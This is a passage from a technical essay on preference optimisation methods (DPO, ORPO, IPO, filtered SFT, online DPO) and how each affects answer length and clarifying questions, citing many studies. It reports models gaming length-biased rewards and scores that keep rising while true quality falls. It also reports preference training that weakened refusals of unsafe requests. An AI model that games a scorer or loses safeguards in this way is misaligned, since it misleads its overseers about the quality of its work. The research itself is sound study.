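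Hong and colleagues proposed odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which keeps the SFT loss and adds a small penalty to raise the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With GPT-4 as the judge, Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, beat an older OpenAI model in 48 per cent of comparisons after SFT, 51 per cent after SFT and DPO, and 72 per cent after ORPO. The contrast between answers evidently helped, but these win rates are poor evidence about concise answers. Lambert notes that models often gained on such benchmarks by writing more, so several benchmarks now correct for length.

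### The bold-header experiment

The clearest demonstration that preference pairs and examples teach different things uses a deliberately trivial task. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) defined an answer's quality as the number of bold section headers in it, because a program can count headers and researchers can vary them at will.

Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response." to a varied set of prompts. To get the training answers, they instructed the same model to write an exact number of sections, then checked the count automatically. They collected 16,384 training points and trained some copies of the model with SFT and others with DPO, choosing the training settings on a separate validation set. Finally, they counted the headers that each copy produced on new prompts.

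| Training | Headers in the chosen answer | Headers in the rejected answer | Average headers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The researchers defined answers with more headers as better. SFT on answers with three headers lowered the average number of headers, because the model had been writing nearly six. DPO on pairs in which three headers were preferred to two raised the average to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. In one printed example, the count rises from 5 to 89, almost every word is in bold, and the argument becomes incoherent.

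The controls make it hard to attribute the result to DPO in general. When the preferred and rejected answers were swapped, the average number of headers fell to 1.1, below both answers in the pair. When both answers had three headers, the average hardly changed. The model evidently learned whether the preferred answer had more or fewer headers and moved past it in that direction, rather than treating three as the right number in any of these runs.

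The run with nine headers fits this account less well. If SFT only copied the number of headers in its examples, that run should have ended near 9, but it ended at 24.6. The other two SFT runs also finished above their examples, though by much less. A few answers with very many headers could have raised the average, or the researchers may have picked the training settings that gave the most headers, but the published figures don't show whether either happened. So SFT can overshoot too, by a factor of nearly three in this run, compared with 27 for DPO.

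The experiment is encouraging for developers who want shorter answers. Suppose a model's answers average 90 words, and the only ranked answers available are 100 and 150 words long. SFT on the 100-word answers would probably make the model wordier, but DPO should make it briefer if length behaves as headers did.

Geng and colleagues found a similar contrast in general ability. They began with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. They removed every answer from a model rated about as highly as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, and called the rest UltraFeedback-Weak. Even the chosen answers in this set came from weaker models than the ones they trained. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, covering areas including knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

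| Model | Before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on weaker models' better answers lowered the 8B model's score by 7.8 points. Training it to prefer those same answers to the weaker models' worse ones raised its score slightly, by 0.6 points, though it did worse on two of the eight benchmarks.

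The gains were larger when the starting model had been through SFT but no preference training. Geng and colleagues took an 8B Tülu 3 model at that stage and trained it to prefer the answers of a 3B Qwen model to those of a 1.5B one. They always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, without judging answers individually. The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B Qwen model also improved the starting model more than SFT on answers from a 72B one. The researchers acknowledge that SFT was at some disadvantage in this comparison because the starting model had already been trained to imitate strong answers.

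A model also learns differences that nobody intended. The larger Qwen model is easier than the smaller one to prompt into unsafe behaviour, and after training on this pair, the Tülu model's average score for resisting such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original preference data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the Qwen pair can't be the whole cause, but Geng and colleagues suspect it explains the additional drop.

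### A target and a direction

These results suggest that SFT aims at a target and DPO at a direction. Geng and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, and there the distinction is explicit. A student with parameters $\theta$ learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. With their simplified preference loss, the average training step is

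$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The student's parameters don't appear on the right-hand side, so each step has the same direction and length however good the student has become. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, this direction can improve a student that is already better than both teachers. But it also contains some of the teachers' errors, which outweigh the improvement if training runs long enough. The proof therefore requires training to stop after a limited number of steps.

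DPO's logistic loss makes the steps shrink as the gap widens. Whether they ever stop depends on the labels. Let $q$ be the share of people who prefer the short bread answer to the long one, and let $u$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log odds between the two since the frozen copy. The average loss on this pair is lowest at

$$u^{*} = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and nine people in ten preferring the short answer, training should multiply its odds against the long one by 9 and then stop, since going further would raise the loss on the labels that favor the long one by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. With 99 people in 100, the factor is 99. If everyone agrees, no finite factor minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as long as training continues. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the general rule that DPO raises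 an answer's probability while its true chance of winning is higher than the chance the model implies.

All the header pairs in each run favoured the same direction, so the labels contained no information about how far the model should go in that direction. A dataset in which every chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one has the same defect, and a model trained on it could learn to give one-word replies. Some pairs have to favour the longer answer, such as full advice on signing a lease over a single line.

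Changing the loss can also create a stopping point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with $(u-1)^2$. This loss is lowest at $u = 1$ and rises on either side, so training has a point at which to stop even when every label agrees. They also point out that DPO's built-in penalty for drifting from the reference model holds only at the optimum, not on the way there. IPO limits how far each pair can shift the odds, but it still doesn't determine how long the answer to the bread question should be.

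SFT does have a stopping point in its loss. In the three-answer example, the step on the concise answer shrinks from 0.9 towards zero as its probability approaches 1. This makes SFT the more natural choice for a developer who can describe the right answer. Raschka sees real uses for pairs, but he says that consistent demonstrations can teach a concise style by themselves. He would add preference tuning only to fix a measured failure that pairs represent well, partly because preference tuning can exaggerate whatever pattern it rewards.

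### When the chosen answer loses probability

A more basic objection to DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both answers become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It can't happen in the three-answer example, where a DPO step always raises the concise answer's probability, but it is common in real networks. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers on a test set were lower after DPO than before.

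Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and single-token answers. They gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model with SFT on the preferred tokens, then used DPO to train it to prefer one token to another. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo 1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The researchers call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to answers much worse than the chosen one. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to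 33.4 per cent.

They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers look alike to the model. Let $S^{+}$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors in which it summarises the text so far, over the chosen answer, and $S^{-}$ the sum over the rejected one. The similarity score they propose, known as CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^{+}, S^{-}\rangle - \lVert S^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. Pairs with a high score contributed most to displacement.

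The bread pair could score high on this measure. The long answer contains the whole short one, so $S^{-}$ equals $S^{+}$ plus the embeddings $E$ of the extra text, and the score reduces to $\langle S^{+}, E\rangle$. That is large if the model's summaries while it writes about rye resemble those while it writes about starch, which seems likely for two passages about bread. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct answers, whereas Raschka wants pairs that differ only in the quality the developer cares about. A pair that differs only in length meets Raschka's criterion, but Razin and colleagues might filter it out.

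Other researchers describe a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. After the point where the two answers diverge, DPO pushes down each token of the rejected answer, like an SFT step in reverse, without a matching push up in the same context. Suppose the rejected token has probability 0.01, the most likely token has 0.90, and a third has 0.09. A step of size 1 changes their logits by −0.99, +0.90 and +0.09, which raises the most likely token to 0.96 and cuts the third to 0.04, although the third was not the rejected token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that confidence in most answers falls much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that preferred programs, dispreferred programs and close variants of both all lost probability under DPO, while the model's most confident output gained. If a model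 tends to write too much, its most confident output is likely to be long. Pairs meant to break this habit could therefore strengthen it if they reject something the model would hardly ever write.

One reply, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises from later work by Rafailov and colleagues, is that the fall should be expected. If we average the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability under the frozen copy, over answers that the frozen copy would write, we get minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can never be positive. So if SFT has already taught the frozen copy to write like the chosen answers, the chosen answers must on average lose probability as soon as the model changes. This explains why displacement is so common, but not where the probability goes. It also can't be the full explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw similar results in models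 that had skipped SFT.

Most other replies accept the problem and try to repair it. One obvious repair is to keep some SFT on the chosen answers during DPO. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for the added loss and got the best chat-benchmark result at 0.03, where the SFT term is initially about 6 per cent the size of the DPO term. Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with high CHES scores protected refusals better than adding an SFT loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, instead attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy, because DPO keeps training against them even though the model already gives them low probability. On that account, preference training itself is sound, but its gradients need regulating. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization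 in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise keeps the pairs, but changes the optimiser to damp the directions in which rejected answers cause the largest swings.

With these repairs, displacement is a stronger objection to careless DPO than to comparisons. Some displacement is harmless. If the 40-word bread answer loses probability to a 42-word answer with the same content, the user is no worse off. The developer should worry if the probability goes to a short wrong answer or to a different long one, and can only find out by reading what the trained model writes. Geng and colleagues found a harmful case among their Qwen pairs. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before, and both the preferred and the rejected answers lost probability during training. They suspect that the rejected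 answers were much better than anything the Tülu model would have written, so that DPO was teaching it to avoid good behaviour.

One counter-example on brevity comes from programming. In fill-in-the-middle tasks, a model has to supply the missing code and then stop, because anything it writes past the gap will clash with the code that follows. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compared three methods on pairs whose rejected answers were plausible but wrong. SFT on the chosen answers alone did about as well as ORPO at avoiding such errors, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The proposed explanation is that the chosen answers were short and ended in the right place, so imitating them taught the model to stop. Any text that differed from the rejected answer could satisfy DPO's loss, including text that ran past the gap.

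The researchers had chosen their examples for difficulty, and they think this selection provided most of what an explicit comparison would have added. Code also has a fixed stopping point, unlike an answer about bread. Still, the result separates two uses of a comparison. In one, a developer has people compare answers to find the good ones, then trains the model only on the winners.

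## The case that a reward on the model's own answers is enough

If comparisons serve only to find good answers, a developer could find them without comparisons, for example with a word count, a test, or a language model that plays the user and tries to complete a task with the assistant's help. Supporters of the third view argue that the important step is scoring the model's own answers, and that human preference pairs are only one source of scores. InstructGPT worked partly this way, because its reinforcement learning used a reward model's scores rather than the pairs themselves.

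### Training on the answers that pass

The simplest method of this kind is filtered SFT. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them, keeps the best or all that pass, and runs ordinary SFT on them. The improved model can then generate the samples for another round. *UFT* (2025) describes a version for reasoning problems, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer.

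Suppose half the people who ask "How do I renew my licence?" mean a driving licence and the other half a fishing licence. A model that guesses "driving" is right half the time, while one that asks first always ends up giving the right instructions. The developer has a simulated user hold the conversation and scores it 1 if the user gets the right instructions and 0 otherwise. The model currently asks 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 conversations, the 10 with a question all succeed, and 45 of the 90 with a guess succeed. The filter keeps the 55 successful conversations, 10 of which contain a question, so SFT on them moves the model towards asking 18 per cent of the time.

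A plain reinforcement learning step on the same conversations has the same effect. The average reward is 0.55, and the step moves each option's logit by its probability times the difference between its own average reward and 0.55. With the options in the order ask, guess, the two steps are

$$\Delta z_{\text{RL}} \;\propto\; \big(0.1\,(1-0.55),\; 0.9\,(0.5-0.55)\big) = (+0.045,\,-0.045)$$

$$\Delta z_{\text{SFT}} \;\propto\; (0.18-0.10,\; 0.82-0.90) = (+0.08,\,-0.08)$$

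The SFT step and the plain RL step point the same way, and the SFT step is longer only because it averages over the 55 successes instead of all 100 conversations. Discarding the 45 failed guesses loses nothing on average at this stage, because the plain RL step multiplies each conversation's contribution by its reward, and a failed guess has a reward of 0.

If SFT continues on the same filtered data, the rate of asking settles at only 18 per cent. The filter kept 45 conversations that contain a guess, and the file doesn't record that another 45 guesses failed. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives the general rule: SFT on weighted samples fits a distribution proportional to the sampling model's probability times the weight, here 0.1 × 1 for asking and 0.9 × 0.5 for guessing. Reinforcement learning samples again after each step, so without a penalty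 for drift it would keep moving towards always asking. Filtered SFT can do the same if the developer resamples after each round, because each round doubles the odds of asking. The rate would rise from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47 and 64 over the first four rounds, and pass 90 per cent in the seventh.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Training without failures pushes a model to stay close to whatever produced the samples, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new ones. Developers often accept this limit because training against old failures can wreck a model, much as DPO can when it keeps lowering the probability of a rejected answer. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that the simpler method, filtered fine-tuning, tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly on reasoning.

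### A bound that loosens

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) put the resemblance in general terms. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the samples and $R(y)$ a reward of 0 or 1. The success rate of the model in training is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

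The equality reweights the old samples so they can be used in place of new ones. The inequality holds because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$. Because $R$ is 0 for every failure, the right-hand side includes log probabilities only for the answers that passed, and SFT on those answers maximises them. So filtered SFT raises a lower bound on the success rate.

The bound is tight at the start, where the ratio $u$ is 1 for every answer. If training then makes a successful answer ten times as probable, its true contribution grows from 1 to 10, but its contribution to the bound grows only to 3.3. The bound is even further off when the probability of a successful answer falls to zero. A model that always asks about the licence succeeds every time, but the bound for it is minus infinity, because it gives the 45 successful guesses a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

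Qin and Springenberg propose to weight the loss on each successful answer by the ratio of its probability under a recent version of the model to its probability when the developer sampled it. Guesses therefore count for less as the model becomes less likely to make them. Updating the weights as the model changes tightens the bound but can make the weights extreme, so the method clips them. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and better results than standard SFT on the same data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found this method somewhat weaker than the rival it proposes.

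A version of the method for graded scores adds an answer to the training set once for every quality threshold it passes. With thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the 40-word bread answer (0.92) would appear three times and the 150-word answer (0.70) once. Training would still encourage the long answer, but less than the short one.

Training on demonstrations also fits this scheme. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) both describe SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, with each success weighted by one over its probability. In the earlier three-answer example, the model writes the concise bread answer a tenth of the time, so the weight is 10. This offsets how rarely the model writes that answer and makes the update exactly the SFT step. A 42-word answer with the same content would get a reward of 0. A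 scorer that accepts any short, correct answer gives the model more ways to succeed than one demonstration does, which is a good argument for the third view. But a demonstration can contain an answer that the model would never have written, and a scorer would never get the chance to reward that answer.

### Why a reward model can beat direct training

Developers who already have preference pairs can train on them directly with DPO, or train a reward model first and use it to score the model's own answers. In theory, the two methods should give the same result. If nine people in ten prefer the short bread answer, DPO at $\beta = 1$ multiplies its odds by 9, as shown earlier. A reward model that fits the same choices scores the short answer 2.2 higher than the long one, because $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Reinforcement learning to the optimum then multiplies the odds by $e^{2.2}$, which is also 9.

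Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the reward models and the language models can express the same set of rankings and both kinds of training reach the exact optimum. When training measures drift from a frozen copy, the network must also be able to represent the best possible model. The result doesn't depend on the number of pairs or the range of answers they cover.

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, the researchers trained small Pythia models to summarise posts. They used the DPO loss in every run so that only the data differed. One set of runs used the fixed human preference pairs. For the other set, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair. This second method is called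 online DPO. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

| Model | SFT | DPO on fixed pairs | Online DPO after SFT | Online DPO after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.2 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 30.5 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 59.4 |

Online DPO won by about six points for both models, without any new human judgements. Longer training doesn't explain the gap, since the runs that started from SFT took the same number of steps. A second pass over the fixed pairs brought the smaller model only to 52.2.

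One possible explanation is that fixed data has gaps. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theorem by other researchers which says that, to guarantee the best result, methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering everything a model might write, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own answers needs data covering only what the best model would write. The bold-header experiment had such a gap, since no pair in its data could have shown that 81 headers were too many. A method that scored the model's new answers could have given such a text a low score.

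Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, partly because their fixed and online runs controlled drift in the same way. They also doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the old pairs. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the smaller model's win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6.

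Their preferred explanation is the generation–verification gap described earlier, which a footnote in the paper illustrates with a maze. Checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every cell. DPO has to learn to generate answers directly from the preference pairs, because the scores it fits come from the model's own token probabilities. A reward model only has to learn the simpler task of judging finished text. Reinforcement learning then has to find a model whose answers score well under that reward model.

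If this account is right, a judge should need a smaller network than a writer. In the researchers' tests, reward models much smaller than the writer picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones. Online DPO's advantage should also disappear when checking is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. Another test scored summaries by their overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see, so an accurate judge would practically have to know that summary. Online DPO did not improve this score (0.354 before, 0.352 after), although a second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358.

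The comparison is unusually well controlled, but it covers only one task and small models, and GPT-4o was the judge in most tests. It also supports only half of the third view. It shows that scoring a model's own answers can be worth the effort, but not that a developer could do without human preference pairs, because the scores came from such pairs.

A clarifying question such as "Which licence, and in which country?" is nearly as short as a two-word summary, and the model decides whether to ask it in the first word or two. By this account, a reward model that judges only that reply might have little advantage over DPO. The advantage could be larger if it scored the whole conversation, since Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that need long-range planning, though they didn't test any.

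### Where the score comes from

The third view faces an obvious difficulty because a model can't learn from a score until someone supplies one. Under the first section's scoring rule, which subtracts 0.002 per word, "Starch recrystallises" would score 0.996 if the checker accepts it as correct, while the better, 40-word answer scores 0.92. Training to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would roughly double the odds of the short answer relative to the longer one, and a user who got the short answer wouldn't learn that bread keeps well in the freezer. Raheja and Pochhi sketch how, in such training, the measured score usually keeps rising as the model moves away from its frozen copy, while the true quality rises for a time and then falls.

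The developer could require any answer about stale bread to include storage advice, but would have to decide that someone who asks why bread goes stale also wants to know what to do about it. The next question will need a different decision. It is easy to score whether an answer is as short as possible, but to score whether it is as short as is useful, the developer needs to know what each user will find useful, and may have to ask people.

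A defender can reply that preference pairs don't avoid this problem either. The people who label them also have to decide what is useful, and they often favour longer answers. With a scorer the judgement may need making only once. In the licence example, suppose the developer subtracts a cost $c$ from the reward whenever the assistant asks a question, and let $p$ be the chance that a guess is right. Asking earns $1-c$ and guessing earns $p$ on average, so asking is better whenever

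$$c < 1-p$$

With a penalty of $c = 0.2$ for asking a question, the model should ask when a guess is right half the time, but not when it is right 99 times in 100. A reward for success alone would favour asking even at 99 in 100. The same penalty applies to every request, including those that no labeller has seen. Its size is still a preference, and it may differ from user to user. The developer could estimate it from human comparisons, but a few hundred might be enough, since there is only one value to estimate.

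As the first section noted, a model that almost never asks clarifying questions leaves the scorer nothing to reward. Some demonstrations would solve this, but then a reward isn't enough by itself for such a model. If the scorer itself needs preference pairs for training, the third view is weakened further, because it becomes a claim about how to use preference data rather than a reason to do without it.

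### Predictions for the two behaviours

For the bread question, the third view predicts that rewarding correct answers with a penalty per word will shorten answers without any preference pairs, at least as well as DPO on pairs that favour brevity. If the checker is crude, answers should become too short to be useful. If it accounts for what each question needs, an answer about signing a lease should stay longer than one about bread. It would count against this view if models trained this way gave short answers to every question even with a careful checker, while models trained on human comparisons learned which questions need longer answers.

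If a reward on the model's own answers is enough, then for the licence request, a simulated user's success should teach the model both to ask and when to ask, even though nobody has marked a question as better than a guess. Filtered SFT should raise the rate of asking gradually, over several rounds. A model with no penalty for questions should ask too many, and a penalty should remove the needless questions first, because they add the least reward.

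## Concise answers: examples, pairs and length rewards compared

A developer who asks for concise answers may want answers of a fixed length, such as two sentences, answers shorter than the ones the model writes now, or answers as short as their content allows. In the third case, the answer about stale bread takes 40 words and the one about signing a lease takes several hundred. Counting words is enough to check for the first two, but not the third.

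Ordinary preference data doesn't reliably help with any of these goals. Training on people's comparisons of general answer quality has often made models wordier.

### How preference training lengthens answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning on preference data came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, Stack ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of replies that a model wrote under instructions meant to make one better than the other. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to score the language model's own answers.

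Reward and answer length both rose on all three datasets. To separate the two, the researchers grouped answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rise within bands made up 2 per cent of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers started close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

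The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
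|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RL on a reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Average tokens after RL on a length target | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate against SFT | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward based only on length, with no information about quality, did about as well as the learned one. But the judges' preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length target wrote about half as many tokens as the one trained on the reward model and won almost as often. The longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model explains the difference. Padding answers with repetition causes a lot of drift, so the penalty may have pushed the model to add description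 instead.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT labels, 59.6 per cent of the Stack labels and 63.1 per cent of the RLCD labels. The WebGPT figure is the most useful of these as evidence of what length people like, because people compared those answers directly, and they preferred the shorter one about 44 per cent of the time. Some of their preference for longer answers may be a preference for content, since longer answers tend to contain more of it.

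The reward models exaggerated this preference for longer answers. Among answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that predictions for most pairs stayed close to even. The confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length is much easier to learn from noisy comparisons than accuracy or relevance.

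Subtracting a length penalty is unlikely to work well when the reward consists largely of a bonus for length. The researchers tried a length penalty, a stronger drift penalty and a rule that excluded long outputs from training. In every run that worked, answers still ended up longer than before reinforcement learning, and the length penalty and the exclusion rule often stopped the reward from rising at all.

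### Why DPO is sensitive to length

DPO also lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue set and 37.9 against 35.2 in the set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On dialogue, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4's preference for the model's answers peaked at the same point, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from its starting point.

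The first cause is arithmetic. DPO compares two answers by how much their probabilities have changed since the frozen copy, and the logarithm of that change is a sum over tokens:

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If each word is one token and training makes every word of both bread answers 1 per cent more probable, the 40-word answer becomes 1.5 times as probable as before and the 150-word answer 4.5 times. The odds of the long answer against the short one triple. Making the model slightly less likely to stop after each word would have much the same effect. DPO can therefore fit a pair whose answers differ in length by making a tiny change at every word, without learning anything from the answers' content.

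This leverage works equally well in both directions. A label that favours the short answer rewards the opposite change, so the sum explains why DPO is sensitive to length but not why its answers grow. The slight lean in the data could supply the direction. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the method itself supplies one. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the derivatives are inversely proportional to those probabilities:

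$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

Longer answers are usually less probable because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. On this account, DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen answer when that answer is longer, and mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answer when the rejected one is longer. In the second case, the probability that the rejected answer loses doesn't necessarily go to the short chosen answer.

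The last step is plausible, but the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on taking the derivatives with respect to probabilities. The two derivatives are always equal in size when taken with respect to log probabilities, which are what the loss adds up.

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation. They used the trained model's probabilities to compute the score that DPO implies for an answer. This score had little or no relation to length on answers from the training data, but length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. So the score can rank the training pairs on grounds other than length and still reward length once the model writes answers longer than any in those pairs. This resembles the bold-header experiment, where the model's output also went far beyond anything in its training data.

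Training only on pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter is a risky way to counter the lean toward long answers. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) took 27,000 pairs with a longer chosen answer and 27,000 with a shorter one from the UltraFeedback preference data, then ran DPO on each set with a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 49.7 to 51.0 after training on the first set and fell to 40.6 after training on the second. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, the second set lowered its score from 37.2 to 6.0. One can't tell from these scores whether the answers had become uselessly short or had failed in some other way.

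### Correcting the loss

Park and colleagues correct for length by adding a margin to DPO's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

They derived it by subtracting $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the reinforcement learning objective and then repeating the steps that lead to DPO. Their dialogue experiments used values of $\alpha$ such as 0.01. With that value, labelling the 40-word bread answer as better than the 150-word one adds $0.01 \times (40-150) = -1.1$ inside the brackets. This raises the initial loss on the pair from 0.69 to 1.39 and the push towards the chosen answer from $0.5\beta$ to $0.75\beta$. A label for the long answer adds 1.1 instead, which cuts the push to $0.25\beta$. At least at the start of training, a label for the short answer therefore counts three times as much as a label for the long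 one.

The margin also moves the point at which training should stop. Let $q$ again be the share of people who prefer the short answer, and $u$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of the short answer against the long one. The average loss is lowest at

$$u^{*} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + 1.1$$

If people are evenly divided and $\beta = 1$, training triples the odds of the short answer. If three in four prefer the long answer, the two terms cancel and the odds don't change. Choosing $\alpha = 0.01$ amounts to assuming that 110 extra words alone would make three in four people prefer an answer, and that only a larger majority is evidence of better content. If nine in ten people prefer the longer of two answers about a lease, again by 110 words, training triples the odds of the longer one despite the length penalty. The penalty per word is the same for every question.

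In the tests, the margin brought dialogue answers and summaries back close to the SFT model's lengths, though they remained slightly longer. Raising $\beta$ also restrains length, but it keeps the whole model near its starting point, while the margin lets the model change in other ways. When Park and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same average length, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the loss with the margin more often, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries.

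Liu and colleagues propose a length-desensitised loss instead. It counts both answers in full up to the length of the shorter one and multiplies the log probability of every later token by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 ignores the later tokens. In the bread pair, the shared opening cancels, so with a factor of 0 the loss compares only the probabilities of stopping after the fortieth word and of writing the forty-first, provided the end-of-answer marker counts as a token.

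The down-sampled loss from Lu and colleagues uses every token in the shorter answer and an equal number chosen at random from the longer one. In the bread pair, the long answer's sum would then omit most of the opening words, so those words would no longer cancel. Training would also make the shared opening more likely, much as SFT does. The method repaired most of the damage from the pairs with shorter chosen answers, returning the average score to 49.7.

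Liu and colleagues compared the corrections on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 user-style requests. The win rates in the table are against a GPT-4 model and are adjusted for length.

| Training | Llama 3 8B with SFT only: tokens | Win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct: tokens | Win rate |
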